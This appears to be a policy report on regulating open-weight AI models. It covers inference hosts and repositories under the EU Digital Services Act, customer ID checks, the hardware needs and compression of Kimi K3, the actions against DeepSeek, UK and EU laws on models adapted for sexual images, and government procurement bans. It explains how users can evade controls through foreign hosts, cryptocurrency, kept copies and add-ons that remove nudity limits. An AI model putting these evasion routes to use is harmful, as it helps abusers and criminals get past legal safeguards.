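| Order | Repository | Inference host |
|---|---|---|
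| Remove a model | Ends downloads there, but existing copies keep working | Ends all use through that host |
| Block users in one country | Possible by internet address, which users can disguise | Possible by internet address and payment details |
| Check identity | Covers only the person who downloads the file | Can cover every customer |
| Keep records | Who downloaded which file, and when | Who used the model, how much and, where privacy law allows, for what |
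| Report abuse | Illegal files and the people who upload them | Suspicious requests, such as repeated attempts to break into a company |

China already imposes some of these duties on inference hosts. Under its Interim Measures, if a company that offers generative AI to the public finds a customer using it illegally, the company must warn, restrict or cut off that customer, keep records and tell the authorities. The EU AI Act seems to have no comparable duty for a company that only runs someone else's published model.

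Monitoring can also drive away legitimate customers. A law firm that doesn't want a host to read its clients' papers may run the model on its own hardware, where no host can notice misuse.

### What the EU requires of repositories

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA) regulates companies that store or pass on other people's content. It places more duties on some kinds of company than on others, as Slaughter and May's *Digital Regulation Essentials* explains. Every company covered needs a contact point in the EU, terms that explain its moderation policies, and an annual transparency report. A hosting service must also let people report illegal content. An online platform, which publishes what its users upload, must have a system for handling complaints as well. A public model repository almost certainly counts as an online platform.

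Suppose someone finds an illegal model on Hugging Face. The procedure is as follows:

1. The person, or a public authority, sends a notice under Article 16 that identifies the file and explains why it is illegal.
2. Hugging Face decides what to do, and tells the sender its decision and how to challenge it.
3. If it removes or restricts the file, it must give the uploader its reasons, a duty that the European Commission notes applies to every hosting service.
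4. Either side can complain to Hugging Face under Article 20, and can then take the dispute to a certified outside body under Article 21. Hugging Face's content policy commits it to taking part, according to ConductAtlas' *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right*.

A repository that receives a notice doesn't have to remove the file, but it can lose its protection from liability if it leaves the file up. According to the law firm Allen & Overy, it loses that protection only if a diligent company could recognise from the notice, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. A court or authority can issue a binding order under Article 9, but the order needs a legal basis in some other EU or national law. Companies that break the DSA can be fined up to 6% of global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency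 under DSA* (2026).

The DSA therefore helps only when another law makes the file illegal. No EU law prohibits publishing a general-purpose model because it is good at hacking, so a notice against Kimi K3 on that ground would fail. If the Commission ordered Moonshot to withdraw K3 under the AI Act, someone could argue that the copies still on Hugging Face had become illegal content. That argument would be weaker for copies uploaded by others, because the order would bind only Moonshot.

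The DSA also forbids governments to impose a general duty on repositories to search for illegal files, so Hugging Face would mostly remove new copies of a banned model as people reported them. A court might order it to block files with the same hash, but that would miss compressed or fine-tuned copies.

The DSA's first serious test on a model repository may concern sexual images. *Unmoderated by Design* (AI Forensics, 2026) reported that Hugging Face gave people access to tools for making such images, and found signs of moderation in only 3% of the Spaces it audited. In July 2026 the Commission was examining the report and pointed to the DSA and the AI Act, according to *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026).

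EU authorities can contact Hugging Face through its French company, which has an office in Paris and answered a consultation on the DSA (Hugging Face, 2024). A platform's main supervisor is the authority in the country where it has its main EU establishment, presumably France in this case, so a German or Italian official would normally have to work through French colleagues. Canada and Australia have less leverage over a company with no comparable presence there.

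The DSA is a poor fit for inference hosts. It defines hosting as storing information that a user has supplied, at the user's request, which describes a host whose customers upload their own fine-tuned models. But a host that chooses K3 itself and sells access to it is generating answers rather than storing someone else's content, so the DSA's rules on notices may not apply.

### Checking who the customers are

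A cloud provider rents out servers, and the customer decides what to run on them. Unlike an inference host, the provider normally doesn't see the requests a model receives, but it knows who pays and how many chips they use. Most proposals for identity checks target these companies.

Microsoft, itself a large cloud provider, wants the US government to make cloud companies screen customers who develop AI and report suspicious behaviour. Its president, Brad Smith, planned to renew that call on 8 December 2026, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models.

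These proposals focus on people who develop AI. Someone who only runs a finished model needs far fewer chips, so regulators won't find them by looking for large training runs.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 has the same problem. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, reports that data centres abroad now need an American licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies with headquarters in China. If points are calculated as in earlier American chip rules, one Nvidia H200, a common AI chip, counts for about 15,800 points, which puts the limit at about 760 chips. The largest open models run on ten or twenty.

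The rule also imposes an identification requirement on data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, according to V³ Aware's *Trump administration issues end-user ID rule for overseas data centers*. The United States can impose this abroad because the data centres want American chips. Faisal reports that Nvidia has started asking companies that rent out its chips for customer lists before it allocates chips to them. Few other governments could get foreign data centres to provide this information.

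An inference host could check individual customers more thoroughly than a cloud provider can. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company asks some users of its closed models for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and that the check typically takes under five minutes. A company selling access to K3 could use the same procedure. But anyone with enough hardware can offer K3, while Anthropic controls who may sell access to Claude, so a K3 customer who doesn't want to show ID can look for a less demanding host.

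Such checks are also hard to introduce quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

### When hosting is a point of control

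Rules for hosts work best when a model is too large for people to run themselves. The memory that the weights need is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, stored mostly at 4 bits each, so the weights fill about 1.4 terabytes. An H200 GPU has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone take up ten of them. The model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the conversations and the number of users.

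Servers usually hold eight such chips, so an operator would need two servers, or one with newer chips that have more memory. The model card lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips as compatible. Eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, which leaves plenty of room.

| Model | Memory for the weights | Smallest number of H200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters at 4 bits | 4 gigabytes | None; a laptop is enough |
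| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters at 4 bits | 336 gigabytes | 3 |
| Kimi K3, compressed to about 2.5 bits | 965 gigabytes | 7 |
| Kimi K3 at 4 bits | 1.4 terabytes | 10 |

Hardly anyone has two such servers at home. If we assume for illustration that a chip rents for $3 an hour, sixteen chips cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. An inference host spreads this cost over many customers and charges each for the text they process. Most people who want to use K3 will therefore go through a host, and a government can require the host to know who they are.

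An extortion gang can easily afford $48 an hour. But it still has to rent the servers from somebody, and an identity check gives it another chance to make a mistake. It does not need a host, however, if it uses an 8-billion-parameter model.

### What weakens the control

Compression reduces the hardware a model needs, and it happens quickly. The British and American testers examined K3 in July 2026. By 5 August, QuantTrio had released a compressed version, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, that ran on a single server with eight H200 chips. QuantTrio also published its conversion program, which takes about 40 minutes on such a server and needs no training data. The compressed model produces about 57 tokens a second for one user, and more than 800 a second in total for 64 users at once.

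Compression loses information. In the layers that QuantTrio cut to 2 bits, the error in the reconstructed weights was about 45% of the weights' typical size. QuantTrio reports no test of the compressed model's performance, so the model may be much worse than the original at long, difficult tasks such as a network attack. Anyone who needs K3's full ability still needs the larger setup.

A user who can accept slow output may not need AI chips to run K3. The model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, so a computer has to read about 52 gigabytes from memory to produce one. A large server whose ordinary memory delivers 500 gigabytes a second could produce at most ten tokens a second. That is fewer than a million a day, compared with around 70 million for QuantTrio's setup. The server might be enough to plan a single fraud, but it could not easily run thousands of automated attacks.

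Smaller models are also improving. A model as able as K3 would have to be almost 90 times smaller to fit on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of spare memory, which means halving its size between six and seven times. That would take a little over three years if developers could halve the size needed for a given ability every six months, or six and a half years if each halving took a year. The estimate is rough, and some abilities may be hard to fit into smaller models, but a licensing system for hosts will gradually become less able to control access to any fixed level of ability.

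Ordering a repository to remove a model is less effective when other sites also offer it. Moonshot's model card for K3 links to ModelScope, a repository run by Alibaba in China, and Nvidia lists the model on its own site. A government that persuaded Hugging Face to remove K3 would still have to deal with both. At one gigabit a second, the full file downloads in just over three hours, so someone who expects a ban can easily keep a copy.

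People also redistribute modified models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told an interviewer that the Chinese model his company used to investigate a break-in at the company was a derivative redistributed by Nvidia, according to Qianlong's *抱抱脸CEO：在使用中国AI模型问题上 美国不要“自废武功”* (2026). An order covering only the Chinese company's own files would not have affected that version.

Finally, customers can use a host abroad. A government can tell internet providers to block a foreign host's website and banks to refuse payments to it. A bank or hospital will probably respect the block because it has lawyers and auditors, but a criminal can disguise their location and pay in cryptocurrency, or rent an ordinary foreign server and install the weights there.

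### How three countries acted against DeepSeek

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models and also runs a chatbot on its own servers in China. In 2025 data protection authorities in Italy, South Korea and Germany took action against the chatbot.

Italy acted first, in January 2025, when its data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis and where it kept them. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority considered this reply wholly inadequate, and on 30 January it used its powers under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to order DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. It also opened an investigation. *DeepSeek faces yet another country-wide ban* (Tom's Guide) reports that the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

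South Korea's privacy commission took a more cooperative approach. According to Fortune (2025), DeepSeek admitted paying too little attention to Korean privacy law, and the commission recommended that it suspend its service while it made improvements. DeepSeek agreed, and the app left the Korean stores on 15 February. People who had already installed it could still use it, though the commission advised caution. The commission later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies abroad without proper consent. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and the app returned to the stores at the end of April.

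In Germany, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) found that DeepSeek had not shown that it had the safeguards Article 46(1) of the GDPR requires for transferring personal data to China. The requirement applies because the EU has not recognised China's data protection as adequate. On 6 May 2025 the commissioner asked the company to stop the transfers, make them lawful or withdraw its app from German app stores. DeepSeek did none of these. The commissioner decided against a fine because it could not have been enforced in China, according to a Bloomberg story republished by The Edge Singapore.

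On 27 June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection instead sent Apple and Google notices under Article 16 of the DSA, calling the app illegal content. According to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*, the app was still available in August, and Google had said "We don't intend to remove the app". The commissioner's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, confirms that both companies refused. The office planned to complain to them under Article 20 and might then go to an outside dispute body.

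Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises two objections by the legal scholar Theodore Christakis. He argues that under the EU data protection authorities' own guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from users is not making a "transfer", so Berlin relied on the wrong article. He also thinks a notice makes Apple and Google judges in a complicated privacy dispute. For a company with no EU office that refuses to cooperate, he would use a binding Article 9 order, which the stores could challenge in court.

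The second objection is stronger. Berlin's legal argument also covers DeepSeek passing data to other Chinese companies for processing on its behalf, which may count as a transfer even if the original collection does not. But an app store can hardly recognise this without a detailed legal examination, so it risks little by refusing. Berlin would have needed a separate legal basis for a binding order, which may be why it used notices.

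The stores' location makes enforcement harder. Berlin had to address its notices to Apple's and Google's companies in Ireland, whose authorities supervise both under the DSA. Germany's national coordinator also passes many complaints about platforms to Ireland. It received 2,033 DSA complaints in 2025 and passed on 237 of them to Ireland, according to heise's *DSA Report*. PPC Land reports that the coordinator sent 255 to other member states in total and opened 26 proceedings itself.

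South Korea won the most concessions from DeepSeek with the mildest measure. The company wanted to stay in the Korean market and was willing to change its policy there. But it told Italy that European law did not apply to it, and it ignored Berlin's request.

None of these actions affected the weights. DeepSeek had released R1, its best-known model at the time, under a licence that lets anyone run, change and sell it. A company in Frankfurt could keep running R1 on its own server while officials in Berlin argued with the app stores. People in Italy could still download an 8-billion-parameter version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers and that is small enough to fit on a laptop.

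These authorities wanted to stop personal data from going to China. A copy of R1 on a German server need not send any data there, so every user who moves to it from DeepSeek's app is better protected. If the authorities had instead wanted to stop people from using R1 to write malicious code, the same move would have defeated their purpose.

Later measures cover more than the app. In October 2026 the United States told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's software, including other companies' products built on its technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The order applies only to the government's own offices.

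### Where the copies and the hosts are

Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). Kimi K3 is available from Moonshot's own service and ModelScope, which are Chinese, and from Hugging Face and Nvidia, which are American. None of the four has its headquarters in Italy, Germany or South Korea, although a local subsidiary may give a government some leverage.

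Download figures are a poor measure of use. An inference host can serve a million customers from one download, while a software developer's automated tests may download the same file hundreds of times and use it for nothing else. The figures also omit copies that people get from each other.

The share of use that goes through each inference host is much harder to establish. Hosts have no general duty to publish how much they process for each model or country, and a company that runs a model on its own server does not have to tell anyone. As a result, no government can say with confidence how much of its citizens' use of open models takes place on foreign servers.

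To estimate how much use an identity rule displaces, a government could require domestic hosts to report monthly token totals for each large model, without disclosing customers' requests, and survey companies about where they buy access. Suppose domestic hosts process 100 billion tokens a month with one model before the rule and 60 billion afterwards. If the survey suggests that customers moved 30 billion of the missing 40 billion to foreign hosts or their own servers and gave up the other 10 billion, displacement accounts for 75% of the drop. Criminals won't answer the survey, so displacement would probably account for a larger share of the drop in harmful use.

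Because distribution is concentrated in the United States, Washington can also decide which models other countries' companies find on the main repository. In the interview about the break-in, Delangue opposed a possible American ban on access to Chinese models. Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the United States had chosen narrower measures by mid-October. A ban might force Hugging Face to stop offering those models, and companies in Seoul or Milan would then probably turn to ModelScope, over which their governments have even less influence.

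## Laws against models adapted to make sexual images

Rules for providers, deployers and hosts mostly leave the modified model itself legal. The main exceptions are laws on sexual images. The UK has passed a law against certain adapted models, and the EU has banned certain finished tools.

An open image model turns a written description into a picture. It usually can't draw a particular private person, and its developer may have tried to stop it from producing nudity. Fine-tuning can overcome both limits. Most people who fine-tune image models leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on file, called a LoRA, to use with them. One add-on might let a model produce convincing pictures of a particular actress, and another might remove its limits on nudity. Some people also adapt models to produce sexual images of children.

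### How many models depicted real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted these versions on public repositories. They started with Civitai, a popular repository for image models where uploaders tag their files. After an initial check showed that almost all models tagged "Celebrity" were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of real people, they collected every model with that tag. For ethical reasons, they did not generate any images.

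They found 34,439 models, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads each. The number of new models per month jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released its open model Flux, and reached almost 2,400 by December.

In a second count, the researchers classified 15,349 versions of Flux and Stable Diffusion, an older family of open models, by name and description. They left out versions that hardly anyone used. On Civitai, 1,884 of 10,191 were meant to depict a real person, compared with 197 of 5,158 on Hugging Face. About 96% of these models depicted women.

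Women were also the subject of 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models. Most were actors or musicians, but more than 1,100 models in the full set had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Some uploaders needed only about 20 photographs to make a model, and many people have that many on a public social media account.

The tag identifies models that depict a real person, whether or not anyone uses them for sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" and fewer than 0.4% "nude" or "nsfw". But Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had good reason to hide what a model was for. The count also leaves out untagged models and those that people exchange privately, and someone who downloads a model once can make any number of images with it.

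A fairly small group did most of the uploading. Half of the 2,804 uploaders posted only one model each, so the other half posted about 96% of the total, and one user posted 975. Banning a few hundred accounts could have removed a large share of the models, at least until the owners opened new accounts.

Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it depicts, but seems to have acted mainly on complaints. Civitai's policy applied to the pictures on its pages but not to the models that could make them, so an uploader could offer a model for generating images of an actress as long as the sample pictures showed her clothed.

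Civitai was much stricter about images of children. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site intended to make photorealistic images of minors, and Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised to make child abuse images. A repository can evidently keep such models off its site if it tries, although people may still exchange them privately.

### The British offence

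Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form". That wording seems to cover an add-on file as well as a complete model, so a court would not have to decide whether weights count as software. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

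The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the file for. Stable Diffusion as its developer released it would not be covered merely because it could produce an illegal image. A version that someone trained for that purpose would be, even if the training took minutes and nobody had yet made an image with it. Williams and colleagues compared criteria for choosing which modifiers to regulate, but none of those criteria works in quite this way.

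People charged with possessing or supplying such a model have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Someone who was sent one without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Police and others working to prevent or investigate crime are also protected. A website that stores users' files commits no offence if it did not know about the model when the user uploaded it and removes it promptly once it does know. A repository therefore doesn't have to inspect every upload, but it can't ignore a credible report.

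The offence covers acts by British citizens and companies abroad. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says the offence will apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland as well as in England and Wales.

The offence was not yet in force at the end of July 2026, when the official text still marked section 72 as "prospective". The law firm Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June as the date the Act takes effect, but only some provisions started then. According to Datalaw's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 new offences*, many others need further regulations to bring them into force. Until section 72 starts, prosecutors must rely on older offences of making and possessing the images themselves.

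The Act also contains offences for tools that make intimate images of adults, often called nudification tools. According to *Online Safety*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, these offences apply to individuals and companies, and the Act also introduces a duty to take down intimate images within 48 hours. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reported in July that the UK planned to have its ban on nudification tools in place by the end of the year.

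South Korea has concentrated on the images. Under a 2024 amendment, people can go to prison for up to seven years for making a sexual deepfake and up to three for knowingly possessing or watching one. The amendment does not criminalize possessing the model, so police who find an adapted model but no images would need another charge.

### What the EU banned

The EU used product law instead. In April 2026, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* argued that national criminal laws on digital sexual violence varied widely, and that a ban in the AI Act would close a gap by holding the providers and deployers of AI systems accountable. The Digital Services Act could not fill this gap. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* explains that the Act can make a platform manage an image generator built into its own service, as with Grok on X,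 but may not cover a separate nudification app.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material.

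A provider may not put a system on the market or into service if either of these applies:

- The system is intended to produce the prohibited material.
- The material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

The second condition covers general image tools whose makers never intended them for abuse. It requires safeguards that match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, given the ways people can be expected to get around them.

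A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. It is doubtful that the ban covers private individuals, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Alexandersson (2026) writes that it does cover them, in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary on a Swedish digital rights site. If they are excluded, a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home would instead be subject to national criminal law, which still differs between member states.

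Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, and victims can complain to them or go directly to court.

### Whether the EU ban reaches a bare file

The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices, so a nudification app is banned even if it is free and open-source. But the ban applies to AI systems, and a file of weights is normally only a model. In a Q&A on the Act, the European Commission treats an interface as one of the components that make a model part of a system. A website where users upload a photograph and press a button is clearly a system, but an add-on file in a repository has no interface and does nothing until someone combines it with another model and a program to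 run it.

Alexandersson concludes that someone who modifies a general model and supplies a finished system for making the prohibited material can be covered, but that it is unclear whether someone who only distributes weights can be. A hobbyist might also argue that distributing the weights was not part of any commercial activity. The British offence avoids both questions because it covers electronic information and does not require the maker to be in business.

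The words "significant technical modification" are just as important for open models. Suppose a company releases an open image tool that refuses to produce nudity, and someone else publishes an add-on that removes the refusal. Training the add-on took skill, but a user only has to download it. If installing it counts as significant modification, the company has probably done enough. If it doesn't, the company may have to show that its safeguards still work after a user installs an add-on that anyone can find, and hardly any open tool could meet that requirement.

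Lawmakers seem to have recognised the difficulty. The preamble to the Omnibus says that a provider's corrective measures should be reasonable for the way it released the system, and mentions open-source releases as an example. Developers can build two of the safeguards it lists as suitable into the weights before release, by cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. It also lists filters on requests and results, and systems that detect abuse, but these work reliably only where the provider runs the model. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so it can still clarify how much the provider of an open release must do.

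| | UK child abuse image offence (not in force in late July 2026) | EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| General image model | Not covered unless someone made or adapted it for such images | Not covered as a bare model; general tools built on it need safeguards |
| Add-on file for such images | Illegal to make, possess or supply | Unclear |
| Finished app for such images | Illegal to make, possess or supply | Illegal to market, put into service or use for this purpose |
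| Repository storing a user's file | Must remove it promptly once it knows | Not normally the provider; may receive a notice under the Digital Services Act |
| Person who keeps the file at home | Commits an offence | Possession alone is not covered |

The ban strengthens the Digital Services Act, because people can now report finished nudification tools to a repository as illegal. These would include many of those that users run in Hugging Face's Spaces. On 2 December the Commission asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading. It did not name any model repository among the recipients.

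### What happened after Civitai banned the models

Pressure from payment companies led Civitai to change its policy before any of these laws applied. In May 2025, Civitai's card processor stopped serving it because the site allowed AI-generated sexual content. That month Civitai banned all models and images depicting real people, which closed the gap that Hawkins and colleagues had described. In July it blocked visitors from the UK rather than comply with the Online Safety Act, Britain's law on harmful online content.

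A payment company can put pressure on a site that needs revenue, but it has little influence over the people who make the models. By the end of 2024, Civitai's users had tipped the makers of "Celebrity" models the equivalent of only about $1,500 in total. People who give their work away can keep sharing it on any site with free storage. The news site 404 Media reported in July 2025 that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

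If Civitai had kept adding 2,400 such models a month, it would have had about 46,000 when it banned them, and the copies on Hugging Face would be about 11% of that total. Displacement was probably higher than this rough estimate, because people could also use other sites or keep their own copies, and they may have saved the most popular models first. But a model that is harder to find will attract fewer casual users. The number of re-uploaded files does not show how many people gave up, so measuring the ban's effect would require download figures for the same models on every major site before and after it.

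Blocking British visitors had an even less certain effect. It did not make the site safer for British women, because people elsewhere could still upload and download whatever Civitai allowed.

Some abusers no longer need a specially adapted model. In 2026, the group AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face, and seven produced a fake nude from a simple request, as Stan reports. Such a tool can work from a single photograph, so abusers don't have to train an add-on for each victim. France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

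This is the best argument for the EU's second condition, because a law that covers only models adapted for abuse would miss a general editing tool that makes the same images on request. The EU can require the tool's provider to add safeguards or withdraw it. But that requirement does not reach a user who downloads a capable editing model and runs it privately. Under the British approach, the user may not even possess an illegal file.

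### When a government can ban a modified model

A ban on the model itself works best under four conditions:

1. Investigators can tell what the model is for from its name, description, training data or results.
2. Almost nobody needs it for a lawful purpose, or the law can list the exceptions.
3. Many of the people who make, hold or suffer from it are in the country.
4. An ordinary model can't easily do the same thing.

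Models adapted to produce child abuse images meet the first two conditions well. They have hardly any lawful use outside police work and safety testing, so removing one by mistake does little harm. A ban on possession also helps when police search a computer for another reason. They can charge the suspect with possessing the model even if the images have been deleted, and can act before the suspect makes new ones.

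Models that depict adults are harder to judge because consent matters. An actor may want a digital double, but the same file would be illegal in the hands of a stranger. The EU's answer is to require a tool intended for such images to include a reliable way to collect and prove the depicted person's consent. A company with a website can do this, but an add-on file can't check for consent. Markéta Gregorová, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, said in Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* that keeping general tools from producing these images would cost very little because most providers already had protections.

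The third condition gives national law much of its force. The victim can often recognise herself and complain, and the offender may well be someone she knows. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school. Local police can find a classmate or a former partner far more easily than a gang abroad. The tests on Hugging Face suggest that the fourth condition is weakening.

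### Models adapted for fraud or hacking

Some existing laws follow this approach. In England and Wales, the Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply an article, including a program or electronic data, knowing that it is designed or adapted for fraud. The maximum sentence is ten years, twice that for the new offence on child abuse image models. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 contains a similar offence for hacking tools. Prosecutors probably don't need a new AI law to charge a seller who fine-tunes an open model on scam messages and advertises it to criminals.

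A model adapted for fraud is hard to identify when nobody advertises it as one. A model trained to write persuasive messages from a bank could be meant for thieves or for the bank's own customer service. Someone who wants to write scam messages can also use a general model and not mention the fraud. Banning adapted versions would punish a few careless sellers but leave most of the ability to write scams available.

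Models adapted for hacking are harder still to ban, because attackers and defenders want similar modifications. A company that tests its clients' security needs a model that will attack a network, and investigators may need one that doesn't refuse to read malicious code, as Hugging Face found when its own systems were broken into. Removing a model's safeguards therefore doesn't show whether the person who did it intends a crime. A government could license security firms to hold such versions, but gangs abroad would keep theirs. The ordinary version of Kimi K3 also attempted a full network attack in government tests, so banning versions adapted for hacking would not put that ability out of the public's reach.

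## Government purchasing rules and restrictions by country of origin

A government can choose which AI its own offices use without making any model illegal. It can ban named products from official devices, exclude suppliers or models from certain countries, or set conditions that every model must meet. Some of these rules cover only a company's app and servers, while others cover anything the company trained, including weights an agency runs on its own hardware.

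### Bans on named products

On 4 February 2025, Australia's home affairs department told federal agencies to prevent the access, use or installation of DeepSeek's "products, applications and web services" and to remove any they found. The department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists the order alongside similar ones on TikTok and Kaspersky, a Russian security company. The order applies to public servants, politicians and their staff, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. The department issued it because DeepSeek collects a great deal of data, which a foreign government could demand in ways that conflict with Australian law. The South Australian Government (2025) repeated this reason in its own ruling.

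Some American states had the same worry. The Florida Department of Financial Services' *Chief Financial Officer Directive 2025-01* (2025) lists birth dates, chat histories and keystroke patterns among the data DeepSeek collects.

The Australian order clearly covers the app, the website and the servers behind them, but it is unclear from the official summary whether "products" also includes downloaded weights. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* settles this for the state's own public bodies. It bans everything that DeepSeek or its affiliates supply "directly or indirectly", but exempts an open-source language model if its whole codebase is open to inspection, it runs locally on a government system, and the agency has taken appropriate precautions.

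DeepSeek's models may not meet the condition on code. The company publishes the weights and the code needed to run them, but not its training data or everything it used in training. An official could refuse the exemption or decide that the code for running the models is enough, depending on how strictly they read the condition.

Bans on one company's products also do not cover similar products. The WA Government (2025) states that its position on DeepSeek does not extend to other AI products. Unless another policy stopped them, officials in Western Australia could have switched to a different Chinese chatbot whose servers were just as exposed.

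Partly for this reason, governments have moved from banning single products to keeping lists. Queensland replaced its separate DeepSeek policy with a general policy on restricted products after less than a month, according to the Queensland Government's *DeepSeek products, applications and web services policy* (2025). The federal government introduced a Deny List in October 2025. According to Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* (2025), agencies had until the end of that month to remove everything on the list, and they must also remove anything added later. They can get exemptions for work such as law enforcement.

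### Exclusion by origin

The United States has gone further for its armed forces. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets American defence policy, and the 2026 version became law on 18 December 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2025). Section 1532 bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, although the defence secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as scientific research (WilmerHale, *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, 2025).

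The ban depends on who developed the AI. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, a summary in a database of AI laws, says that the ban covers AI developed by DeepSeek, its owner High Flyer or associated companies. The ban therefore seems to cover DeepSeek's weights even on a Pentagon server with no internet connection. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* adds that it extends to successor models and to technology from companies that High Flyer has supported or in which it indirectly owns 20%.

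Another section of the same law bars DeepSeek from American intelligence agencies' systems. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* notes that this section uses the term "covered application", so it is less clear whether the ban applies to model weights by themselves.

Neither section clearly settles what happens when an American company fine-tunes a Chinese model and sells it under a new name. Two proposals from 2026, both described by Zhou, would settle it. The China FIREWALL Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 1 October, would stop all federal agencies from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 lists ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu, the developer of GLM. It also covers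 models "substantially derived" from theirs by fine-tuning, compression, merging or distillation. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October.

The word "substantially" could be hard to apply to Cursor's Composer 2. Cursor started from Moonshot's weights, but a defence contractor whose programmers used the model could argue that it was mostly American because Cursor did most of the training. Distillation is even harder to police, because a model trained on another model's answers need not contain any of that model's weights.

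### Conditions for every model

Japan relies mainly on purchasing conditions. Version 2.0 of *The Guideline for Japanese Government’s Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (Japan's Digital Agency, 2026) took effect on 1 September 2026. National ministries must follow it, except for systems that handle state secrets or other sensitive security information. It applies to suppliers through their contracts with ministries.

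*Reading DS-920, Japan's Government Guideline for Procuring Generative AI* (Hamamoto, 2026) counts 33 requirements in the guideline's procurement checklist. Twenty are standard, seven apply only in certain circumstances and six can earn a bidder extra credit. A supplier normally has to name the model and its version, protect the system against manipulation, limit false and harmful answers, and allow a later switch to another model. Under the guideline, the ministry should recheck quality, bias and security after a major update before letting people use the updated model.

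The guideline identifies high-risk uses by whether errors could do serious harm, who will use the system, and whether an official checks the output. One of its examples of a high-risk use is a tool that writes and sends email replies without anyone reading them first. If a planned system is probably high-risk, the ministry must report the plan to an expert advisory board.

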